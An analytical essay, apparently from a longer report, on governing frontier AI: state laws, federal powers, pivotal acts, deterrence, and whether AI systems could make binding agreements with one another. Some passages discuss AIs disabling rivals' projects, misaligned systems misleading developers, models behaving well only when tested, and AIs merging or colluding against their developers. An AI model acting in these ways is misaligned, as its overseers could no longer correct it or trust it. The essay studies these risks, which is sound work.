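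The states have gone furthest. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have a common core, according to OpenAI, which wants Congress to build on it. The laws deal mainly with what companies must assess and disclose. California, for example, requires regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models that companies use internally. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

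Disclosure rules help only if companies take them seriously. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with California's law but kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as the one it really uses. A rival or regulator who read only the legal document would learn less about how the company makes decisions.

The laws' sponsors don't think the laws are enough. In September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked the leading developers to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, with independent verification, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The companies, however, were asking the government for help because they couldn't coordinate alone.

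Federal law has changed much less. When Amodei published his principles, Congress had not passed a law that set a speed limit or required the tests he wanted. President Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*.

The Democrats' control of Congress from January may help, but Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Companies that want a binding federal law before then therefore have to win over either Trump or many Republicans in Congress.

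### Powers the government already has

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could make companies slow down today with almost no preparation. The government could order them to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training. Later it could require, for example, 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so a company that used this share to improve its models would be giving the results to its rivals. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to decide what counted as safety research.

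Eventually the group would prefer to limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate how likely each company's work was to let AI take over irreversibly, and the government might allow each company a 1 per cent risk per month. In its example, the group assumes that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, and it puts the risk without any limit at 75 per cent. With three companies, the monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 42 per cent over those 18 months. But a slowdown is meant to lengthen that period. Over 30 months, the same limit would allow about 60 per cent, so the government would have to tighten it as development slowed.

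It is less clear which law would permit such orders, and the AI Futures Project concedes some of its proposals may need Congress to act. The Defense Production Act, which could also protect voluntary agreements from antitrust law, lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and facilities and compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests the government could use this authority to take over so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. But companies would argue in court that a law for securing supplies doesn't allow the government to make data centres do less computing.

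Emergency economic powers look no safer. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the main law granting them does not authorise tariffs. A president who used that law to ration AI training would also be putting it to a new use.

Still, the government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without waiting for a new law, and the companies complied. The restrictions limited who could use the models, which does little to stop a company from using them to build their successors. Nolan adds that the administration acted with few rules and little transparency. The government might therefore gain some time in an emergency by using its existing powers, but only if the president wanted to, and he could also use them to favour some companies over others. The AI Futures Project thinks limits on computing power would be harder to abuse in this way than judgements about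 risk, because the limits would apply equally to every frontier company.

### Would the companies write the rules for themselves?

David Sacks in effect accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes a similar charge against Amodei's principles. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks rules for companies that can afford large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

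Rules can protect large companies by imposing fixed costs. If compliance cost $100 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 20%. Amodei's proposal avoids most of this problem by exempting smaller companies. A newcomer would face the cost only as it approached the frontier, when it would already be spending billions on training.

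Amodei's capability thresholds would also restrain the leader first. If Anthropic reached a threshold in March and needed three months to meet the safety requirements, a rival three months behind would catch up in June. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose this. It also wouldn't want states to be able to impose stricter rules, or to remain liable for harm after following the rules, yet thezvi quotes Amodei insisting on both. OpenAI's wish for federal law to override state laws on frontier safety fits the accusation better, although a company might also want a single standard for practical reasons.

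Other parts of Amodei's programme would benefit Anthropic. He supports three bills (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) as ways to hold back China, and they would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The companies that know most about frontier models will inevitably advise the agency that sets the thresholds, and they could steer it towards safety methods that only they had mastered.

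Motives matter less if the rules are hard to manipulate. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports pacing only if no handful of organisations controls the mechanism and many countries, fields and universities have a say, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). Microsoft sells AI, so he has his own interest in who controls it, but the condition is sensible. A public agency could meet that condition more easily than the private standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning.

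The companies' lobbying doesn't always match their statements. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's law, says tech companies have long announced one policy while paying lobbyists to seek the opposite. Axios reports that he cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Yet in June OpenAI called for frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI objects only to rules that differ from state to state. But Congress had not made such audits compulsory either, so a company that defeats a state's audit law leaves that state without compulsory audits for now. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that governments have yet to require.

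Anthropic has a better record on this point, since Amodei publicly fought a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI when there was no federal law to replace their rules. But both companies have sought an antitrust exemption, which would give them more freedom, along with rules that would restrict them. If Congress offered only the exemption, their response would help show how much they wanted the rules.

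## Could they jointly use advanced AI to stop others from building dangerous AI?

The laws that Anthropic and OpenAI want may come too late, and American law can't stop a developer in China. In principle, the leading developers could get around both problems by using their own advanced AI to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, with or without permission.

### What a pivotal act is

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, did the most to develop this idea of a pivotal act. The term dates from a 2015 article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* explains that the article reserves the term for actions that would make a large positive difference a billion years later. A treaty that permanently ended dangerous AI development would count, so a pivotal act need not involve force. But most of the debate is about a narrower kind, in which whoever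 first has a powerful enough AI uses it to prevent anyone else from building a lethal one.

Yudkowsky's standard example in *AGI Ruin* (2022) is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run AI. He says he doesn't advocate this, but uses it as a placeholder to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He expects any real candidate to be just as far outside what politicians would consider. In a 2021 dialogue with the researcher Richard Ngo, he says he has a different act in mind that would be easier to do safely, but he doesn't reveal what it is, so nobody can check whether it would be easier.

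An AI that did one job and stopped might not need the nearly complete understanding of human values that an AI running the world on people's behalf would need. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons. The AI could ask its users what they meant when an instruction was unclear. Its builders could limit its abilities to those the task required. The task would have a definite end, so the AI would have no reason to keep gathering resources. And a single task, such as curing cancer without harming the patients, is probably easier to specify than everything that matters to people. Arbital says this approach might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

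Yudkowsky would therefore choose the task that required the least dangerous thinking. When Ngo suggested using AI to speed up alignment research, Yudkowsky replied that engineering would be safer, because alignment research would require an AI to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. The leading developers have instead chosen to use AI for AI research. Anthropic already relies on its models for much of this work, though they are much weaker than the AI Yudkowsky was discussing.

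### Four premises

The case for a pivotal act depends on four premises:

1. Soon after the leading developers can build AI that could kill everyone, others will be able to do the same.
2. Nobody can persuade all of them not to.
3. The leaders can build an AI that is powerful enough to stop the others and safe enough to use.
4. The others will stay stopped.

Yudkowsky told Ngo that, at best, only a few developers would have AGI for somewhere between three months and two years. After that, too many would have it for all of them to be careful. Even if every large developer held back, that would only delay the danger unless chips and algorithms stopped improving everywhere. The American lead over China, perhaps seven months, falls within his range. Even Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who opposes pivotal acts, accepts Yudkowsky's premise in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022).

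One of Critch's readers thought the world might survive other people's dangerous AI if the first AGI were safe, because it could develop vaccines, deter attackers and help rivals to reach agreements. The leaders could also give their safety methods away. But a careless developer might not use methods that slowed it down, and the defences would have to work every time. If the defences had an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping each dangerous system, they would have only about a 60 per cent chance of stopping all of the first ten.

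Critch argues that a company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it reaches AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders to persuade them to help bring in regulation. Some readers found this too hopeful. Governments have not agreed on a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous in order to study them, even though its danger is easier to understand than that of AI and far less money is at stake.

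Events in 2026 partly support Critch, since evidence about particular models led the US government to restrict who could use them, but not to stop anyone from building better ones. MIRI still argues for much stronger measures. In *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), MIRI describes its comparison of four ways to govern AI that is about to surpass humans, of which it prefers a global halt.

According to Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, MIRI changed course mainly because alignment had turned out to be so hard, not because persuasion had become easy. This is a problem for the third premise, which Yudkowsky himself has done as much as anyone to undermine. He argues that no weak pivotal act exists. An AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop everyone else, and if people could stop everyone else without a dangerous AI, they could do it now. The developers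 also couldn't practise, so they would have to train the AI on safer tasks and rely on it to behave just as well the first time it did something that could kill everyone.

Limiting the AI to one task may not help as much as Arbital suggests. In a discussion below the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that an AI that has to ask people for every instruction would be at a great disadvantage. He argues that it could instead predict what they would say, and he expects most of its mistakes would be harmless. Yudkowsky replies that predicting people reliably is much harder than teaching an AI to avoid side effects. If Christiano is right, a limited AI is much slower but only a little safer.

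Another difficulty, raised by Wei Dai, is that a small team could never be confident that it had found every hidden fault in its AI. A cautious team would therefore never launch, which would make the plan pointless, and a team that launched anyway would be reckless. However, a team might reasonably launch an AI with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it was sure that a rival would otherwise launch one with a 50 per cent chance. The team would be relying on its own estimates, though, and if each developer overrated its own safety and underrated everyone else's, each could conclude that it had a duty to launch first.

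Destroying the world's chips would not stop others for long, because factories would make more. The developers would have to stop people from rebuilding, and governments whose property they had destroyed would treat them as enemies. They would need to hold off armies, or win governments over, for as long as the danger lasted. That looks more like a permanent world government than a single action. An AI that could do all this safely might be nearly as hard to build as one that people could trust with everything, in which case choosing a limited task would gain little.

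The plan works only if all four premises hold. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be 24 per cent. Supporters could accept a figure like that. Steven Byrnes, partly playing devil's advocate in his reply to Wei Dai, says the argument was always that this was a very bad plan and every other plan was worse. Critics therefore have to compare it with other plans.

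### What the intention does

Critch makes that comparison harder for supporters by arguing that planning the act does harm even if the act never happens. A company with such a plan would need staff who were willing to attack other people's property. These staff would find it hard to work with other institutions and come to distrust colleagues who seemed less committed. If they ever got a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them. Because employees change jobs, other developers would hear of the plan and race harder, partly out of fear for their own safety.

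In the race model, a developer's fear that a rival will shut it down would raise enmity, because the developer would value that rival's success much less. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, as in the earlier example, a rise in enmity from 0.4 to 1 would increase the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent.

A plan could still be worthwhile if it was likely enough to succeed. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if nobody plans a pivotal act. A known plan makes rivals hurry, which raises the risk to 25 per cent if the act never happens, but the risk falls to 5 per cent if it does. The plan then reduces the overall risk only if the developer has more than a one-in-four chance of carrying it out. Some of Critch's readers think he should have attempted this kind of comparison. They believe one developer acting alone is far more likely to succeed than all the major governments acting together,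 even after allowing for the fear it would cause.

Critch thinks humanity should develop the ability to shut down dangerous AI in an emergency, but that AI companies should not be the ones to do so. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he suggests that many institutions could each contribute part of a large change. His example is a much more secure internet, along with a network of devices that could switch off hardware running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but he would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies designed, built and installed different parts of it. The process would alarm fewer people because it would change the world gradually and nobody would control all of it.

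Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague, and that somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. Other readers asked how the network would avoid false alarms, what it would do about a rogue AI in China or Russia, and whether an AI could hack it. These are fair questions. A process that forced unwilling countries to take part would also share many of the faults of a pivotal act. But unlike a developer planning a secret act, participants in a process could answer these questions in public and in stages, and could stop if the answers were bad.

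Another objection is that the concept of a "pivotal act" is misleading. A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* complains that it encourages people to look for heroic actions, although complex systems rarely become safer that way, and that it replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve.

### Karnofsky's minefield

In *Racing through a minefield*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a less heroic strategy. He compares AI developers to people racing across a minefield where a single mine could kill everyone. A cautious developer that goes too fast may step on a mine, but if it goes too slowly, a less careful developer may get ahead and step on one.

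He recommends that cautious developers do several things at once. They should work on alignment, measure the dangers and demonstrate them to others, and avoid racing one another. They should be selective about what they share. For example, they might publish a method for detecting deception, show evidence of a dangerous ability only to governments and other careful developers, and give their model weights to nobody. They should support worldwide monitoring led by states. Once their AI is safe enough, they should quickly deploy it for defence, so that other people's dangerous AI can do less harm.

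His *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022) applies this to an imaginary company, Magma, and an imaginary international monitoring agency. In the first phase, Magma believes it is close to transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but it doesn't have a safe version yet. It must weigh extra time for safety against the danger that somebody else will deploy first. In the next phase, Magma has safe and powerful AI, and its main task is to reduce the danger from everyone who lacks it. In the last phase, misaligned AI is under control and the world can turn to other problems, such as who holds power.

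Unlike a pivotal act, most of these activities would be useful even if the others failed. Better computer security, for instance, would help whether or not governments agreed on monitoring. A company could also do most of this work openly, which would avoid much of the fear Critch worries about.

However, the line between defence and attack may blur. A developer that uses AI to fix weaknesses in its own network is only defending itself. Fixing strangers' computers without their permission would be illegal in many countries, even if it made them safer. If the developer disabled a rival's training run because it expected the result to be dangerous, that would be close to a pivotal act. A group that began with defence could therefore drift into attack, especially if its defences began to fail.

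### One decision, several developers

Suppose five developers each have an AI that could carry out a pivotal act, and the act would do more harm than good. Each developer decides independently and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly choosing to go ahead. If any of them may act alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It can arise even when every developer means well, because the outcome depends on whoever most overestimates the act's value. A larger group is more likely to include someone who is badly mistaken.

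A coalition could reduce the danger by voting. If each developer also has a 90 per cent chance of approving an act that really is good, these are the chances that an act goes ahead:

| Who must approve? | Harmful act | Good act |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring unanimity is very good at stopping harmful acts, but it would also block a good act 41 per cent of the time. If good and harmful proposals are equally likely, majority rule gives better results on average unless a harmful act would cause more than about 47 times the damage a good act would prevent. The case for unanimity is weaker than it first appears, because although a harmful act could kill everyone, so could the AI that a good act would have stopped.

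Voting works only if the losers accept the result. A developer that could carry out the act alone might decide that the others were making a fatal mistake and go ahead anyway. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that such a developer should ask why several competent people with similar evidence disagree with it, and defer to the group. It would be safer for the developers to split up something the act required, such as computing power or the credentials for running the AI, so that none of them could act without the others.

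The table's figures also hold only if the developers make their mistakes independently, which they probably would not. They hire from the same small group of researchers, read the same papers and may use the same outside evaluators. Each might ask its own AI for advice, and AI systems trained in similar ways might give the same bad advice. If the systems were misaligned, they might mislead all five developers on purpose.

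Suppose each developer still has a 10 per cent chance of approving a harmful act, but half of that comes from a mistake they all share. Under unanimity, the chance of a harmful act rises from 0.001 per cent to 5 per cent, a 5,000-fold increase. Under majority rule, it is only slightly higher, at 5.1 per cent. Extra votes do little to prevent shared mistakes, so a coalition would gain more from adding a member with different methods and evaluators than from adding another company much like the rest.

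### Keeping the secret and dividing control

A joint act would be harder to keep secret than an act by one company. Suppose it took six months to prepare and each company needed 20 people who knew the purpose, each with an independent 0.5 per cent chance per month of revealing it. The chance of a leak would be 45 per cent with one company and 84 per cent with three. The companies would also have to hide the work from embedded evaluators, and Anthropic, whose shares now trade publicly, would have to hide an enormous risk from its investors.

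They could announce the plan instead, but that would give their targets time to prepare. Secrecy would also remove the main safeguard against shared mistakes, since outsiders couldn't point out faults in a plan they didn't know about.

Before using AI to stop others, the companies would have to agree on who would control the result. Keeping that agreement would be hard because stopping others might make one company far more powerful than the rest. Suppose three developers agree to share control equally, but two of them think there is a 30 per cent chance that the third, which operates the AI, will keep all of it. Each of the two then expects 0.7 × 1/3, or about 23 per cent, of the control. If one of them thinks it has a 25 per cent chance of winning the race alone, and it ignores the danger of racing, it will prefer to race.

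In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a similar problem between two competitors. The laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. This can work even when the leader can't credibly promise to pay the laggard, because the shared knowledge leaves the laggard able to race again if the leader breaks its word. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

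A pivotal act would remove that kind of threat, because outsiders who could no longer build advanced AI would have nothing to threaten the coalition's members with. A member that didn't control the AI might also lose its leverage. Partners would therefore want guarantees that took effect before the act, such as divided control of the computers. A promise to hold a vote afterwards would give them little protection if one company could ignore it.

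### Seizure and sabotage

Governments could also stop the developers. The companies' data centres and most of their staff are within reach of American police and courts. If officials learned that several companies were preparing to disable other people's AI projects, they could shut down the work. They could also take over the work and use the AI for their own purposes, and the more powerful the AI seemed, the more they would want to. Fear of seizure might lead the companies to act sooner, with less testing.

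They could avoid this by involving the US government from the beginning, which could give them legal authority at home and protect their data centres. But the president would then probably have more say than the developers over how to use the AI, and other countries would see the act as an American attack, which could start a war.

Rival states might attack before the AI was ready. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no major power would let another gain overwhelming dominance through AI if it could prevent it. A rival could spy on the AI project, covertly disrupt its training runs, attack its computers openly or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Since all sides could do this to each other, each would have reason not to try for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction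 that deters nuclear war.

They want states to strengthen this deterrence by making clear how they would respond to a bid for dominance. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and making projects transparent enough that states don't attack harmless ones by mistake. They criticise calls for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, because China would notice it and respond. A coalition preparing a pivotal act would have the same problem, because ending everyone else's AI projects is close to what dominance means.

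Suppose a government rates the harm from a rival's dominance at 100 and the harm from retaliation for sabotage at 20. If sabotage was certain to work, it would be worthwhile once the government saw more than a 20 per cent chance of the rival's AI project succeeding. If sabotage worked only half the time, the threshold would be 40 per cent. A coalition that openly said it meant to stop everyone else would make an attack on itself more likely, even if its AI was years from being able to stop them.

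Deterrence has the advantage of not requiring states to trust one another, but it works poorly if they can't tell how close a project is to success. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and a country with surviving missiles can retaliate afterwards. But a bid for dominance through AI could look like ordinary research until it suddenly succeeded, and by then it might be too late to respond. States would have to attack early, on weak evidence, and their targets might hit back. A developer could also spread its work over many sites or make progress through better algorithms, which are harder to sabotage than a single data centre.

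Deterrence could still support a slowdown. If the United States and China each believed that the other would wreck any attempt to race ahead, both would have less to gain from racing, and inspections would help each show that it wasn't trying. BlueDot Impact's *Global vulnerability* recommends combining deterrence with this kind of assurance, informing developers about the risks, and making credible promises to share AI's benefits and influence.

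### Who would restrain the coalition?

If a pivotal act succeeded, a few company heads with no mandate from the public could decide who was allowed to build AI anywhere in the world. Wei Dai argues that most people would not have trusted MIRI, or any similar group, with such power if they had known about its plan. A coalition of companies would have the same problem, and its members would also have commercial reasons to abuse their position, for example by calling every competitor dangerous.

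Arbital points out that limiting an AI to assigned tasks prolongs the temptation to misuse it. With an AI that acts on its own, people are tempted mainly while they are building it, but with one that follows orders, they are tempted for as long as they use it. After it had stopped dangerous projects, they could order it to stop a newspaper or an election.

Joint control would help somewhat, because one ambitious chief executive would need the others' consent. But requiring consent doesn't protect people outside the group. The members could all gain by extending their powers, and might then easily agree to do so.

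The developers could build restrictions into the AI, for example by training it to refuse any order beyond the original task or to stop after a fixed period. If the training worked, this would be more reliable than a promise. But an AI that refused misuse might also refuse to let its users correct a mistake, and in an emergency it could be hard to tell misuse from correction.

Courts, legislatures or an international body could also supervise the coalition. They would represent more people, but they could enforce their orders only while they could still shut down the AI or cut off its computing power. They would need that ability before the coalition acted, and the coalition would have to accept that they might forbid the action. The coalition could show good faith by agreeing to this outside control before using its AI against dangerous projects.

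## Could the AI systems make agreements that their developers cannot?

Two rival companies that want to slow down can only promise each other that they will. Two AI systems might be able to make stronger commitments, because each could read the other's code, test a copy of the other, and rewrite itself so that it could not break the agreement. They might then settle disputes that their developers could not, though possibly against their developers' interests.

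Copying an AI system may be as useful as reading it. If a system would break its promise in 1 per cent of cases, a rival that ran a copy through 300 independent cases would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. A chief executive cannot be tested this way. A copy could also work as an inspector. A company could send a copy of its AI to a sealed computer, let it examine a rival's model, and allow it to report only whether the rival was complying. The copy would then be deleted, so it would not retain the rival's secrets as a human evaluator would.

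### Why rivals miss a better deal

An agreement can leave both sides better off than a fight because it saves the resources that fighting would destroy. Suppose two equally strong sides want the same 100 units of resources, and fighting would destroy 30 of them. Each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 70, so it would get 35 on average by fighting. Any split that gives each side more than 35 is better for both. The resources could be computing power or territory, and the fight could be a war or sabotage.

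Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why sensible leaders ever fight when such splits exist. He doesn't think it is enough to say that no world government stops them, or that one side expects to gain from a war, because neither answer explains why the two sides don't agree on the likely result in advance and avoid fighting. He finds two explanations convincing.

One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and can get a better deal by exaggerating that strength. If each thinks it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, each expects 52.5 from a fight, so no split of 100 can satisfy both. Talking may not correct their mistakes, because each knows that the other has a reason to bluff.

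The other explanation is that one side may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Suppose the two sides are equal today, but by next year one of them will have a 90 per cent chance of winning. A fight next year would be worth only 7 to the declining side. The rising side can promise it 40, but next year it could offer 7 instead, and the declining side would gain nothing by fighting. The declining side foresees this, so it fights now, while it can still expect 35. A state that thought its rival was close to recursive self-improvement would be in much the same position as the declining side.

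Fearon also considers whether wars happen because the sides want a prize that nobody can divide, such as a throne. He finds this explanation less convincing, because the sides can usually compensate the loser or draw lots.

AI systems might overcome both of the main problems. A system with a hidden advantage may keep it secret so that its rival can't prepare a defence. But the rival could first bind itself to give a larger share to any system that proved such an advantage. If the advantage gives the system an 80 per cent chance of winning, a fight is worth 56 to it, so it would do better to reveal the advantage and accept a binding offer of 60. A rising side could likewise write its promise into every system it built from then on, provided that the declining side could check that it had done so.

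### Programs that read each other

Theorists have studied such promises in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In one variant, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses on its player's behalf. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

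His own program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If only one does, it defects and the other player gets at most 1. Two selfish players can therefore cooperate without an enforcer in a game that they play only once. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the program will defect against a version of itself that differs only by a comment in the code. Companies that wrote their programs separately would never produce exact copies.

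*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of code with a proof about what the code does. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. As long as its logic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so nobody can exploit it. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and it seems that they could equally well both defect.

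Löb's theorem, a result in logic about formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic, rules this out. If such a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so both programs find the proof and cooperate. This works even if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages. It also works if they search only for proofs up to a certain length, provided that the limit is high enough.

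FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. They designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. For the second proof it uses a slightly stronger set of axioms, without which it could not cooperate with itself. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, but defects against programs that always cooperate, which then get nothing.

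A program could also run the other program instead of proving what it will do. But if both programs do this, they run each other in an endless loop. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses randomness to end the loop. Its program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its response. When two of these programs meet, each keeps running the other until one cooperates outright, which takes 20 steps on average at 5 per cent. Every program in the chain then copies that answer, so both players cooperate.

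Oesterheld's program loses a little to a program that always defects, because it cooperates outright in 5 per cent of cases. The defecting program gets 3 in those cases and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.1, which is still much less than the 2 it could have had by cooperating. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

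Oesterheld's program needs no proofs and responds only to what the other program does, not to how it is written. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the program also cooperates with a proof-based FairBot, so rivals wouldn't have to agree on one design in advance. Unfortunately, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* finds that his method doesn't generally extend to three or more players, and there are at least three leading developers.

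### Merging goals

Two AIs that cooperate through their code must keep checking that neither has changed it. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggests that they could merge instead. He compares them to companies, which can merge to avoid some of the bargaining and contract enforcement that trade requires, but then have to stop their managers from pursuing their own interests. The two AIs could build a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, and transfer everything they owned to it. Each would have to check the new AI only while they were building it, which Dai thinks is much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running.

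Choosing the weights is difficult because a successor that follows them can leave one AI with nothing. Suppose the two AIs from the earlier dispute agree on weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and each values every unit equally. Their successor will spend all 100 units on the first AI's goal, because each unit spent on that goal counts for 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the other. The second AI gets nothing, so it would rather fight, which would give it an expected 35 units. The AIs could avoid this by drawing lots to decide which goal the successor pursues, with at least a 35 per cent chance for each.

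The same weights work better if each AI values extra units less the more it has. If x units are worth √x to an AI, the successor will divide the units about 69 to 31. A fight would give each AI an even chance of 70 units or nothing, which it values the same as a certain 17.5, so both prefer the merger. They would do so for any weight on the first AI between about 0.32 and 0.68. Merging makes a deal easier to enforce, but the AIs still have to bargain over the terms, because the first would want a weight near 0.68 and the second a weight near 0.32.

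Dai suspects that any society of AIs would eventually merge into a single AI. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that robots would respect human property because they would need the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. But in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that AIs that could merge wouldn't need laws for that. He also thinks an AI that let people shut it down or change it probably couldn't merge with one that didn't. If merging brings large advantages, developers that keep control of their AI may fall behind those that don't.

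### What stands in the way

The most capable AI systems are neural networks, whose weights nobody can read like ordinary code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* concedes that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large network will do. A rival could instead run a copy of the network, but would learn only how it behaves in the cases the rival tries. A network that could recognise a test might comply with an agreement only during tests.

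Merging has the same difficulty, because a neural network doesn't contain a written list of goals to average. Two AIs could still train a successor together on examples that both approved, but they would have to solve the alignment problem themselves, and each would have to make sure the other hadn't hidden anything in the training data. AIs that understood neural networks much better than people do might manage this. They would probably already be powerful enough to be dangerous, though, so their agreements might come too late to help developers slow down.

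The system a rival inspects may also not be the one in use, which is a problem for human evaluators too. A joint successor solves this only if both sides hand over everything, because a side that secretly kept some computers and a copy of its old AI could later go back on the merger.

Even perfect commitments could make matters worse, because they make threats as credible as promises. In the dispute over 100 units, one AI could rewrite itself so that it would always fight unless it got 64. The other could read this in the first AI's code and would give in, since 36 is better than the 35 it could expect from a fight. Each AI therefore has a reason to commit first, perhaps before it knows much about the other. If both commit at the same time, they together demand 128 units and have to fight. They could protect themselves by refusing to give in to threats, but they would then need to agree on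 which demands are extortion and which are only hard bargaining, which is one of the hardest parts of the theory.

### How today's models behave

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can cooperate when their interests conflict. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison, tested six models on four games. One was the prisoner's dilemma above. In another, three players each had one unit to keep or contribute, and the game multiplied the contributions by 1.5 and divided the result equally among all three. If everyone contributed, each player ended up with 1.5 units, but a player who kept its unit while the other two contributed got 2. When the models played a game only once, with nothing to support cooperation, all six always defected.

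Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of support:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again and again, and remember what happened.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners but can see how each new partner has behaved.
- **Mediation.** A player can let a neutral program choose for it. For example, the program could cooperate if both players use it, and defect on behalf of a player who uses it alone.
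- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on what they do. In the prisoner's dilemma, if anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay it 2, cooperating always brings 2 and defecting always brings 1.

Contracts and mediation led to the most cooperation. Repeated play was much less effective when the models' partners varied. In simulations where the more successful models became more common, cooperation increased under these arrangements. The models mostly explained their choices by self-interest, so they apparently cooperated because the rules made cooperation in their interest. This is encouraging for anyone who can write and enforce such rules. But the game enforced the contracts in the experiment, and rival AIs in the real world would need another way to enforce theirs.

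The AI systems would also have to negotiate the terms. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a bargaining test in which self-interested agents write their own contracts, ranging from plain language to formal terms. A formal contract is easier for a program to carry out, but plain language may cover exceptions better.

Models have also played games in which they can read each other's programs. Earlier programs were poor at using this information. In a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code, the top three ignored it and played randomly, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026). Language models do better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed them 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always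 cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was correct about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. That may not be reliable enough for a treaty, because if two cooperative programs each had an independent 88 per cent chance of recognising the other, both would succeed only 77 per cent of the time.

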